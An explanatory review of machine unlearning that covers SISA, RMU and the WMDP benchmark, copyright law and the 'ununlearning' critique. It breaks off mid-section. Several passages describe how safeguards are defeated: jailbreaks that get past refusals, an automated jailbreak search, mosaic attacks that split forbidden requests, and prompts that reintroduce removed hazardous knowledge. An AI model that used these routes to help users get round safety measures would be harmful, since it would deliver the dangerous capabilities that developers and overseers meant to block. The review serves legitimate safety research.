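# Critical reviews of machine unlearning for law and AI safety

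## What machine unlearning is and what was expected of it

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Cauwenberghs and Poggio worked on the idea more than twenty years ago for support vector machines, an early type of classifier, and called it "decremental learning". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that technical experts and policymakers have looked to unlearning since about 2016 as a way to comply with European data-protection law. With the rise of generative AI (models that produce text or images), they also began to hope that it could remove copyrighted or dangerous material.

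### Why a trained model cannot be edited like a database

A database stores each record separately, so a company can find a customer's row and delete it. A neural network consists of parameters rather than separate records. Parameters are numbers that together determine the network's output, and the largest Llama 3 language model has 405 billion of them. Training starts from random values and adjusts them slightly after each small batch of examples to reduce the model's error.

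Suppose one person's medical record is in batch 50 and affects the adjustment made to the parameters after that batch. The training procedure then computes the adjustment for batch 51 from the altered parameters, and so on to the end of the run. An engineer who had logged the batch 50 adjustment could not remove the record's effect just by subtracting that adjustment afterwards, because every later adjustment depends on it.

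Randomness in training also makes unlearning hard to verify. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that training draws its batches at random and often runs on parallel processors whose timing varies, so two runs on identical data can end with different parameters. Different parameters therefore don't prove that the data differed, and nobody can confirm that a record has been removed by inspecting the parameters alone. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that caps how much any single example can influence a model, does not solve the problem either, because the cap has to stay above zero for the model to learn anything.

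A training dataset, unlike a model, is something like a database, in that engineers can find a record and delete it. The dependable way to remove a record's influence from a model is therefore to delete the record from the dataset and train a new model, which is often prohibitively expensive for the largest systems.

### The forget set and the retrained reference

Retraining is expensive, but it is the standard against which unlearning methods are judged. The forget set, $D_f$, is an exact list of the examples in the full training dataset $D$ whose influence should disappear. The remaining examples form the retain set, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. The retrained reference, $\theta_r$, is a model trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. An unlearning method takes the model trained on $D$ and the list $D_f$, and returns an altered model $\theta'$. The method succeeds to the extent that $\theta'$ resembles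 $\theta_r$.

Training is random, so retraining on $D_r$ repeatedly would give a slightly different model each time. Unlearning therefore has to be judged by comparing probability distributions over models rather than two individual models. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) strictly defines unlearning as exact when $\theta'$ follows the same probability distribution as $\theta_r$. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between the two distributions stay below some tolerance. Researchers may measure that distance on the parameters or on behaviour, such as the answers to a set of prompts.

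One widely used measure comes from differential privacy and has two settings, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $S$ of possible models it requires

$$\Pr[\theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with $\theta'$ and $\theta_r$ exchanged. In words: take any property a model might have, say that it completes a certain patient's name with the right diagnosis. The chance that the unlearned model has this property may exceed the chance that a retrained model has it by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The reverse must hold too. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, a property that 20% of retrained models would have may turn up in at most about 22.2% of unlearned ones. With both settings at zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

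Under this definition, an unlearned model may still answer a question about the forget set if a model retrained without that set could answer it from other data.

### Exact unlearning with ten shards

An exact result is also possible without full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which limits in advance how far any one example's influence can spread.

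A hospital with 10,000 patient records could split them into ten shards of 1,000, train a separate model on each shard, and take a majority vote of the ten predictions for each new case. If a patient then asked for her record to be deleted, the hospital would delete it, discard the model trained on that shard, and train a new one on the remaining 999 records. Because the other nine models were never trained on her record, this provides the same guarantee as retraining all ten, for about a tenth of the work.

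Slicing reduces the amount of retraining further. If the hospital had fed each shard to its model in ten slices of 100 records, and had saved the parameters before each new slice, it could go back to the parameters saved before the third slice, where record 4,217 first appeared, and resume training without that record.

The saving shrinks as the number of requests grows. If ten randomly chosen patients request deletion on the same day, their records will on average fall in six or seven of the ten shards, and thirty requests will affect nearly all ten. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests stays below about three times the number of shards.

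Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less of it. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy (how often the correct label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained network reduced that drop to about two points.

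Sharding is little help for a large language model already in use, because the developer has to set up the shards before training starts. Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot add them afterwards to a model such as Llama 3 405B, which was trained without them. Methods with a proven approximate guarantee do not solve this problem. Researchers designed nearly all of them for classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels, the proofs rest on assumptions that practical systems do not always meet, and the methods require very heavy computation at the scale of a language model.

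### The methods used on language models

Most work on language models therefore modifies the finished model, or the system around it, to change the output. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to increase the model's error on the forget set. Preference-based suppression, such as negative preference optimisation, trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as the worse choice, which makes them less probable. Representation misdirection disturbs the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) when it processes text about the unwanted topic. Editing overwrites a particular association so that the model gives a different answer about some person or fact. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know" or to decline. Filters do not change the parameters, but block certain prompts before they reach the model or certain outputs before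 they reach the user.

Yoon and colleagues, who sort the field in roughly this way, stress that these techniques do not generally guarantee a model that resembles the retrained reference. In Bogen and colleagues' terms, these techniques are methods of suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely, rather than removal, which eliminates the influence of specific training data on the model's parameters.

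### What lawyers and safety researchers hoped for

The oldest hope for machine unlearning concerns personal data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to have companies delete their personal data, with some exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on the data as well as the stored records. Bogen and colleagues call that reading common but unsettled. If it is correct, a company that receives a request has two bad options. It can delete the whole model, which was also trained on thousands of other people's data, or it can retrain. Batching requests would reduce the number of retraining runs, but a company might still have to retrain the same model many times.

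Unlearning promised companies a way to comply with deletion requests, and Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for this use. They set a strict standard, under which the company must produce a model that could plausibly have come from training without the person's data and must also convince the person that it has done so. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is critical of unlearning but calls privacy and legal compliance its most viable application, because a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data points.

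People also hoped unlearning could address copyright complaints. By 2023 the plaintiffs in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta* were in court over the use of copyrighted works in training. Under a US legal procedure called notice and takedown, an online host removes infringing material after the rights holder complains. Unlearning looked like a way to do the same for models. A company that received a notice about a novel would remove the novel from the model and keep the rest. According to Bogen and colleagues, advocates wanted unlearning to address both word-for-word copies in the output and looser copying of creative expression, such as the look of a cartoon character.

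Removing hazardous knowledge differs from deleting a particular record on request. The developer wants a model that cannot help someone build a weapon, wherever the relevant knowledge came from. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning by pointing to weaknesses in the alternatives. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers get around refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. Developers can also keep hazardous texts out of the training data, but an attacker may put the information back through further training. If the provider removes the knowledge just before deploying the model, a successful jailbreak should yield nothing useful.

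To test such claims, Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It soon became the usual test of unlearning for safety. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Because publishing real weapons knowledge would help attackers, the questions serve as a proxy for it, covering precursors, neighbouring topics and components. To check the proxy, the team held back 122 biology questions that it judged too sensitive to publish. The models it tested scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

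Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A good unlearning method should lower a model's score towards 25% without reducing its scores on general tests such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many academic subjects. Li and colleagues drew a firm conclusion only from low scores. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it has learned into the steps needed for a weapon.

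They also supplied a method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It adjusts the model to reduce a sum of two penalties,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The first penalty pushes the model's activations on hazardous text away from their normal values. The second keeps its activations on harmless text from Wikipedia close to those of the original model. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. For biology, the hazardous text came from research papers that the team used to write the questions. These papers represented a whole field of knowledge, so they were not a forget set in the strict sense of listed training examples. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%.

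"The WMDP Benchmark" also tested unlearning beyond benchmark scores. An early version of the paper, which used a forerunner of RMU, ran an automated jailbreak search against a larger model, Yi-34B. The search broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps but had extracted nothing from the unlearned one after 2,500. This is encouraging, but the test used only one question from each of two fields. The same forerunner left Zephyr-7B's college-level biology largely intact but sharply reduced its scores in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the target. The paper did not try to unlearn chemistry because of doubts that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. It also acknowledges that the approach does not stop someone who has downloaded an open model from training the knowledge back in.

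In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), written by experts including nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, said that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities from general-purpose AI systems", referring to help with explosives, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. Ideally, it said, the unwanted behaviour would not return under attempts to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, or after a little further training. It acknowledged that methods often fall short of robust unlearning and may damage knowledge worth keeping.

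General critiques of these hopes began to appear in the same year:

- Mid-2024, Google DeepMind preprint: Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that a user can bring removed knowledge back through the prompt, even after exact unlearning.
- 2024, with a version at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025: Bogen and colleagues argue that deleting training data and controlling outputs are separate goals, and that unlearning is no general-purpose solution for privacy, copyright or safety.
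- January 2025, preprint: Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot by itself control dangerous capabilities, because models can rebuild them from harmless knowledge.
- 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Seoul: Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should keep the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a listed forget set.

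## The argument that removed knowledge can return through the prompt

Even if unlearning worked perfectly, a user could put the missing knowledge back by writing it into the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". A plainer name is in-context reintroduction, which also covers knowledge the model never learned. Reintroduction depends on in-context learning, a language model's ability to do an unfamiliar task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

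The argument applies only to content regulation, where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, regardless of which training data the ability came from. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy. This makes sense, because a patient who wants her record out of a model gets what she asked for once the model no longer depends on it. The unlearning has not failed if someone who already has the record pastes it into a prompt.

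### The tiger example

Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms and theorems. Axioms are the smallest units, the facts and assumptions that a model takes as given, and theorems are whatever follows from them. Their toy example has six axioms, all features of animals: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Three animals are the theorems:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
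- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose the developer forbids the concept "tiger" and removes it perfectly. The model keeps "big" and "striped" because they also describe zebras, and "cat" because cats are allowed. A user can therefore type that a tiger is a big, striped cat, or give that description an invented name, and then ask about the animal.

The developer could try to remove the features too, but the tiger depends on five of the six axioms, and each of those five is also needed for at least one permitted animal. The model cannot describe a zebra without "striped" or a cat without "tail". Real knowledge overlaps less neatly. This makes the developer's task harder in one respect because, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, it is not always obvious what a model can infer from a set of harmless facts.

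They also put the idea as an informal condition. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{X}$ the material that the developer wants gone, and $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning. Reintroduction succeeds when

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}).$$

The left side is what the original model produces when asked about tigers. The right side is what the unlearned model produces when given the same questions with extra text in front. If the two are about the same, unlearning has made no difference to a user who knows what text to add.

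### Why exact unlearning does not prevent it

Exact unlearning aims to match a model retrained without the removed data, which in this example is a model that never saw a tiger in training. No unlearning method can leave a model with less knowledge of tigers than this one. Yet a user can explain tigers to this model too, so it fully meets the definition of unlearning and still fails the developer's purpose. Shumailov and colleagues add that imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse.

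This last step is the weakest in the argument. Many methods used on language models suppress outputs instead of trying to match a model retrained without the removed data. Suppression can go further than removal, leaving a model unable to use a fact even when the user states it.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, using two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, and TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. After applying six unlearning methods to 5% of the data, they asked about the removed facts both with and without the correct answer in the prompt. On Gemma-2B-IT, every method reduced performance when the prompt contained the answer, by 15.5% to 100%. The model treated with RMU, the method that Li and colleagues released with the WMDP benchmark, scored 0.00 out of 1. In one case, the prompt stated that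 an author had grown up in Karachi. The model treated with RMU produced a string of repeated letters, and the one treated with negative preference optimisation said she had grown up in Tokyo.

Peng and colleagues regard this as a fault, since a user may have every right to paste in her own records or a chapter of a book. To correct it they added a term to the unlearning objective:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(q,c)\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U_{q,c} \parallel O_{q,c}).$$

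Here $q$ is a question about a removed fact, $c$ is a text that contains the answer, and $S$ is the set of such pairs. $U_{q,c}$ and $O_{q,c}$ are the unlearned and original models' probability distributions over possible answers when the prompt contains both $q$ and $c$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Training with this term pushes the unlearned model to treat information in the prompt as the original model would. On Gemma-2B-IT, adding the term raised RMU's score from 0.00 to 0.99 when the prompt contained the answer, but only from 0.00 to 0.01 when it did not.

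Much as Shumailov and colleagues predicted, the modified model cannot recall the fact but uses it as soon as someone states it. The unmodified model contradicts their claim about imperfect methods, at least for simple prompts. A safety team might prefer it, although a model that produces gibberish near a forbidden topic is of little use to people working on neighbouring topics. Because the main tests put the forget set's own wording into the prompt, they leave open whether a user could get around the suppression by describing the subject under a new name, as in the tiger example.

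*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that placing five examples from the forget set in the prompt did not restore the removed knowledge in Yi-6B after unlearning by gradient ascent. This may not be evidence against reintroduction, because damage to the model's ability to use its prompt may explain the result just as well as successful removal does. In Peng and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2B-IT, gradient ascent was among the methods that reduced the use of supplied answers to almost nothing.

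### Filtering and responsibility

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who uses unlearning to regulate content still needs filters, either inside the model or outside it. The filters would have to run for as long as the model was in use, because a user can try to reintroduce the knowledge at any time. Cooper and colleagues cite the paper in their broader critique, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

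Shumailov and colleagues cite *LLM Censorship*, a 2023 paper by David Glukhov and colleagues, on the limits of filters. One limit is that the meaning of a query depends on its context. "Where do the big striped ones sleep?" is harmless in a conversation about zebras but forbidden after the user has defined a tiger. Another is the mosaic attack, in which a user splits a forbidden request into permitted pieces and combines the answers. A filter also has to recognise a tiger under another name, so it must contain some of the knowledge that unlearning removed from the model.

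The developer could instead leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse requests about the topic. That requires the developer to foresee each harmful use, and mosaic attacks would probably defeat it too. Refusals can also reveal information, because a user who describes ten animals and is refused on only one learns which one is forbidden.

Reintroduction also makes responsibility hard to assign. If a user contributes one harmless fact and the model derives something forbidden from it, the user could be to blame, or the developer who left the other facts in the model, or whoever published the missing one. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to the old philosophical question of whether an act belongs to the person who carries it out, the person who orders it, or the maker or designer of the tool. They leave the question open but conclude that, because several parties can supply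 knowledge, unlearning should not be the only means of enforcing a content policy.

### How much the user has to supply

The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. Its informal condition does not limit the added text, so a prompt that contained every answer would satisfy it, since the model would only have to copy. A user who can write such a prompt does not need the model. The argument therefore matters for safety only where the model adds something substantial to what the user typed.

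The distinction between axioms and theorems helps explain which removed knowledge is easy to reintroduce, although Shumailov and colleagues do not use it for this purpose. Once the user has defined a tiger as a big, striped cat, the model can infer that a tiger has a tail, but not how long a tiger is pregnant, because that does not follow from the definition. Reintroduction is therefore easy when the removed knowledge follows from what the model retains, and hard when it consists of separate facts that the user would have to find and supply one by one.

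The language model talkie gives an idea of how much a model can learn from its prompt. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained the 13-billion-parameter model only on English text from before 1931. For Python programming, it is close to a perfect example of a model that never saw the forbidden material. *Introducing talkie*, the model's announcement, describes a test in which such "vintage" models saw some example Python functions in the prompt and then tried to write others.

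In the published example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote a correct decoder. So a few examples were enough for the model to write working code in a language that did not exist when its training text was written. But the decoder is the encoder with a plus sign changed to a minus, so nearly all the code came from the prompt, and the model added only the idea that decoding reverses encoding. The scoring was also generous, since each model had 100 chances at a problem and needed only one success.

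In the opposite case, the user may not have to supply anything, because the model still contains all the premises. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied this with an invented family network of 100 people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules of inference. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone who extracts them can use the network's rules to deduce the removed fact.

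Let $K$ be the facts that the model knew at the start, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed, and $R$ the rules. Write $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ for everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules. Wu and colleagues count a fact $k$ as deeply unlearned only if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

Preventing a model from deducing one removed fact can require removing more than ten facts. Wu and colleagues tested four methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 55 target facts. For each target, they looked for a minimal set of facts whose removal would block the deduction. On average, no method removed at least 80% of such a set while preserving at least 80% of the model's other facts. The best result at that level of removal came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which preserved 77% of the other facts.

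That directly supports the claim that removing a theorem leaves its premises behind, and that removing the premises damages permitted knowledge. But Wu and colleagues asked the models for individual facts and applied the rules separately, so they did not test whether any of these models would make the deduction and so reintroduce the removed knowledge. The problem has persisted beyond the models they studied. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026) still criticises standard benchmarks, including TOFU, for overlooking whether the target can be reconstructed from related knowledge.

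### Stronger reasoning, longer prompts and search tools

A model that reasons better can derive more from a short description, so the user has to supply less. Longer prompts let a user who does not understand a subject paste in a whole manual. How much either helps depends on how well models learn from unfamiliar text.

In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,899 tasks based on material that models were unlikely to have met in training, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Without the accompanying documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

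These figures suggest that reintroducing a complicated body of knowledge was unreliable in early 2026, but they probably understate what a determined user could get. A task counted as solved only if the response met every requirement on a checklist, which averaged 16.6 requirements, and someone seeking forbidden information might be content with a partly correct answer. Results also varied a lot by type of task. On legal and regulatory material, where models mostly had to find and apply stated rules, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. The tiger definition is a very simple case of this kind. Where models had to infer a pattern from data or work within a simulated environment, they solved about 11% of the tasks on average.

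Setting GPT-5.1 to high instead of low reasoning effort raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2, a later model, scored 18.1%. Longer inputs lowered the success rate, so pasting in a whole manual may work worse than choosing the relevant pages, which takes some expertise. All ten models are now old for this field, and newer ones may do considerably better. *CLBench-V* (July 2026), a benchmark that includes visual material, still reports wide differences between models in how well they use identical contexts.

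A model with a search tool can find the missing knowledge itself. If it can look up "tiger" on the web, the user doesn't need to know the definition, or even that the model lacks it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) allowed for this by counting evidence available for retrieval as part of a model's knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. They argue, however, that a person with a search tool could use it directly, so the model probably adds little.

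The objection is strong when the answer is on one page that a novice could find and follow. It is weaker when the relevant facts are scattered across many technical papers and the hard part is selecting and combining them, since a capable model could do that work for the user. CL-bench does not measure this, because Dou and colleagues put all the necessary material in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit in reintroducing knowledge through the prompt if the model stays on its provider's servers. The provider could keep dual-use knowledge out of the model and store it in a separate database, which the model would consult only for trusted users.

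## Why deleting training data does not control outputs, with copyright as the example

Even perfect deletion of training data does not determine what a model will produce, because a user can explain tigers to a model that never saw one in training. Bogen and colleagues treat this as one case of a broader mistake, assuming that control over training data gives control over outputs. Copyright is a useful example because a dispute can concern the copies a developer makes during training, the pictures or text the model later produces, or both.

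The paper has 37 authors, with A. Feder Cooper listed first. They include machine-learning researchers such as Percy Liang and Yejin Choi, law professors such as Pamela Samuelson and Mark Lemley, and policy researchers such as Miranda Bogen and Miles Brundage. The collaboration began among the organisers of a Washington workshop held by GenLaw, which brings together specialists in generative AI and law. Reviewers at a second workshop, at ICML 2024, commented on early drafts. The first full version appeared in December 2024 and a revision in October 2025. The paper was an oral presentation in the position-paper track at NeurIPS 2025.

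Two of the critique's authors, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Nicolas Papernot, helped invent SISA, the sharding method for exact unlearning, so the critique comes partly from people who helped build the field. Because Papernot and four others also worked on "UnUnlearning", the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

### Removal and suppression

Suppose a model's training data contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". Bogen and colleagues call this observed information, because it appears directly in the data. Latent information does not appear there, but the model can derive it from what does. If one sentence says Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday, and another says Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. This inference may be wrong, since Carlos might attend by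 video call. The paper also describes higher-order concepts, such as Spiderman, Cubism or mathematical reasoning, which combine a great deal of observed and latent information. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say where latent information ends and a concept begins.

A developer can remove observed information, such as Susan's number, by deleting the sentence that contains it and retraining the model. But the inference about Carlos has no record of its own to delete. The developer could delete one of the two sentences it is based on, but would have to choose which, and the model would also lose whatever else it had learned from that sentence.

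Suppression works on outputs, so a developer can at least aim it at inferences and concepts. The developer can change the model, add filters, or use the system prompt, a standing instruction that the system adds to whatever the user types. None of these guarantees that the unwanted output will never appear. Bogen and colleagues think suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and is closer to alignment, the training that steers a model towards the behaviour its developer wants.

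### Five mismatches between goals and methods

The paper's central claim is that people who ask for unlearning often want one of these things and get the other. It describes five mismatches.

Suppressing an output does not remove the data behind it. If a law obliged a company to delete certain photographs from its training data, the company would not comply by installing a filter that blocks outputs resembling them, because the model would still depend on the photographs. The same filter might be enough under a law that concerned only what users see. How the material gets out could also matter, since a court may treat a leak that needs an elaborate attack differently from one that needs only an ordinary question.

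Removing data does not reliably suppress the output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted phone number, which a model might still generate from what it has learned about other phone numbers. This is possible but not very worrying, because a US number has ten million possible combinations even when the area code is known. A model retrained without Susan's sentence would almost never connect her name with the right number.

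The Spiderman example is stronger. If a developer removes only the official images, the training data still contains photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form would probably work, but the model would be useless for much else. The developer has to choose a list between these extremes, and many different lists are defensible. The retrained reference is well defined only once somebody has fixed this list, the forget set, and each list leads to a different reference.

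A model's outputs also depend on the prompt. Suppose a patient has her hospital record removed from a model that keeps the records of many similar patients. A user who types in her age and address may still get a correct guess about her illness. "UnUnlearning" describes a related problem, in which a prompt reintroduces the knowledge that was removed. Researchers confuse the model with its outputs when they test unlearning by asking questions, because the answers show how the model responded to those questions but not what its parameters contain.

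A model's outputs are also distinct from how people use them. Bogen and colleagues compare this with software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. The model, the scores it gives to a population and a magistrate's decision to refuse bail are separate. A developer can change the model and perhaps the scores, but no change to the model determines what the magistrate does. They call this point obvious, but include it because some people who expect unlearning to control outputs also expect it to prevent misuse.

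Finally, unlearning has side effects. Deleting a set of facts may change a model's answers about apparently unrelated ones, and suppressing one topic usually affects related topics, as it did with virology in Li and colleagues' tests. In the extreme case, a developer can make unlearning work by removing so much that the model no longer produces anything useful.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that removing training data does not ensure the suppression of related outputs. How serious this problem is depends on the target. Removal works well for an arbitrary fact that appears in one place, but badly for anything that many sources repeat or that a model can piece together, including most famous fictional characters.

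### What counts as copying

US copyright protects original expression, such as a particular drawing or paragraph, but not the ideas or facts in it. Anyone may draw a cartoon mouse, but a drawing that takes too much from Disney's protected drawings of Mickey Mouse may infringe, even if it wasn't traced from any of them.

The test is substantial similarity, meaning that the new work takes enough of the old one's protected expression. Courts apply it case by case, and its common versions are subjective. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), a federal appeals court found that a photograph of Michael Jordan in mid-leap did not infringe an earlier one. The two photographs shared a general idea but did not express it in similar enough ways.

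An engineer cannot turn this test into a formula, because a colour scheme may matter when it comes from one work but not another. A developer who wants to suppress infringing pictures therefore has to use a substitute, such as closeness to a set of known images, which will block some lawful pictures and allow some unlawful ones. Bogen and colleagues add that a method tuned to prevent copies of one picture of Mickey Mouse may not prevent copies of another, let alone of other Disney characters.

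Even a substantially similar work may be lawful if it is a fair use. This defence depends on the facts of each case, including the purpose of the new work and its effect on the market for the original. A parody that borrows a character to mock it has a good chance of qualifying. A free PDF of a textbook has a poor chance, because it adds nothing new and people download it instead of buying the book.

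Under this defence, courts have accepted some internal copies that a company makes while developing a new kind of product, as in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), which concerned Google's scanning of library books. Copies of training data might qualify on similar grounds. An output that closely resembles the original work is harder to defend unless it parodies or comments on that work. If courts apply the same reasoning to generative AI, removal will address the copies that are more likely to be lawful anyway, while suppression will address those more likely to infringe.

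Neither approach can separate fair uses from unfair ones. The same picture of Mickey Mouse might appear in a satirical article or on a lunchbox, and the model cannot detect how it will be used. A user who generates the picture and keeps it private is unlikely to face liability. If the developer deletes the source material, both the satirist and the lunchbox maker lose it.

Bogen and colleagues leave open the legal status of the trained parameters, which could change this balance. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, describe a German case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters are themselves a reproduction under copyright law. The court held the company operating the model responsible, not the user. On that view, filtering the lyrics from outputs would leave the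 infringing copy in the parameters, and the company would have to remove it.

### Mickey Mouse without Disney's images

CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work. Its training data contained no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World. When a user types "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas can produce a recognisable mouse that a court might find substantially similar to Disney's.

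Bogen and colleagues present CommonCanvas as an example of the retrained reference. It is much like the model that would result if Disney demanded the removal of its images from another image generator and the developer retrained that generator without them. Mickey Mouse still entered CommonCanvas's training data through other people's photographs. A tourist, for example, can license her photograph of a man in a Mickey Mouse costume without owning the character's design.

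The example shows that an infringing output is possible even after perfect removal, but not how often one would occur. The paper includes only one generated image, no court has ruled on it, and few characters appear in as many holiday photographs as this one. For an illustrator whose drawings exist only on her own website, removing her files might well achieve what she wants.

A stricter developer could also delete photographs that show the character on a toy, T-shirt or mural in the background, if someone could find them all. Users could still generate the character by describing it in the prompt. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove images of other cartoon mice and perhaps other rodents, even though none of them infringes copyright.

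A filter, the natural response, has to recognise what it blocks, as with the tiger. The developer of a Spiderman filter will probably have trained it on pictures of him, so the system as a whole still contains him. Facebook had the same problem when it tried to stop intimate images from spreading without consent. To recognise the images, it asked the people pictured to upload them to a separate tool.

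Handing over the images was a real burden for the victims in the Facebook case, but the problem seems milder in copyright. A filter that only outputs yes or no does not give anyone a picture of Spiderman, and the images used to build it are internal copies, which courts have sometimes allowed. Overblocking is a more serious objection, since a filter broad enough to be effective will probably also block parodies and other superheroes in red and blue. Filters also protect only the systems that contain them. A company that releases its model for download, as Meta does with Llama, cannot attach a filter to the parameters, so everyone who builds a product on the model has to add their own.

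### What a retrained model proves in court

Lawyers might want to use unlearning as evidence in copyright cases. To win, an artist has to prove that the defendant copied her work, because independently creating a similar work is not infringement. An AI company could therefore retrain its model without her drawings, show that the new model still produces the disputed picture, and argue that her drawings cannot have been the cause.

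Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect. The company has removed the artist's own files, but the dataset may still include duplicates under other names, fan art, parodies and photographs of merchandise. Some of these may be lawful, but what the model learned from them came originally from the artist. Scharrenberg and Sun cite evidence of a similar problem in language models. A 2025 paper by Jia and colleagues found that a model could pass tests on the listed texts and still be able to reproduce material derived from them, such as fan fiction.

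The artist could instead try to show that a model retrained without her drawings no longer produces the picture. This is more convincing, but training is random, so the picture might have disappeared even if her drawings had stayed in the training data. Even a single model produces different pictures under different settings.

A simple case shows how misleading a single comparison can be. Suppose that half of all models trained on a certain dataset draw the artist's character when given a certain prompt, and that including her drawings makes no difference to this. An expert trains one model with the drawings and one without. The chance that only the first draws the character is

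$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25.$$

So in one case out of four, the artist would seem to have proved that her drawings mattered when they did not. The expert could get much better evidence by training twenty models of each kind and comparing how often the character appears, but nobody could afford to do this for a large model. Someone would also still have to decide which pictures were similar enough to count.

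This evidence is weak but has some value, and it supports the company's case less than the artist's. If the character appears in most models trained on the drawings and in hardly any trained without them, the drawings very probably contributed. If it appears equally often in both groups, the company has shown little until it rules out other copies in the data, which is close to impossible in a dataset of billions of images.

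### Style and content after the exact copies are gone

Scharrenberg and Sun tested how unlearning affects outputs that resemble a work without copying it exactly. They work from EU law, which protects "the author's own intellectual creation". On their reading, this can include characters, plot and narrative voice as well as the exact words, but most tests of unlearning measure only whether the exact words reappear.

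The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, and passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900. The works are out of copyright and served as stand-ins for protected ones. Another language model wrote a request to go with each passage, asking for a scene with particular characters or events, which gave about 480 pairs. Because the small model struggled with old Dutch, the experiment used machine translations into modern Dutch and English, with a separate model for each language.

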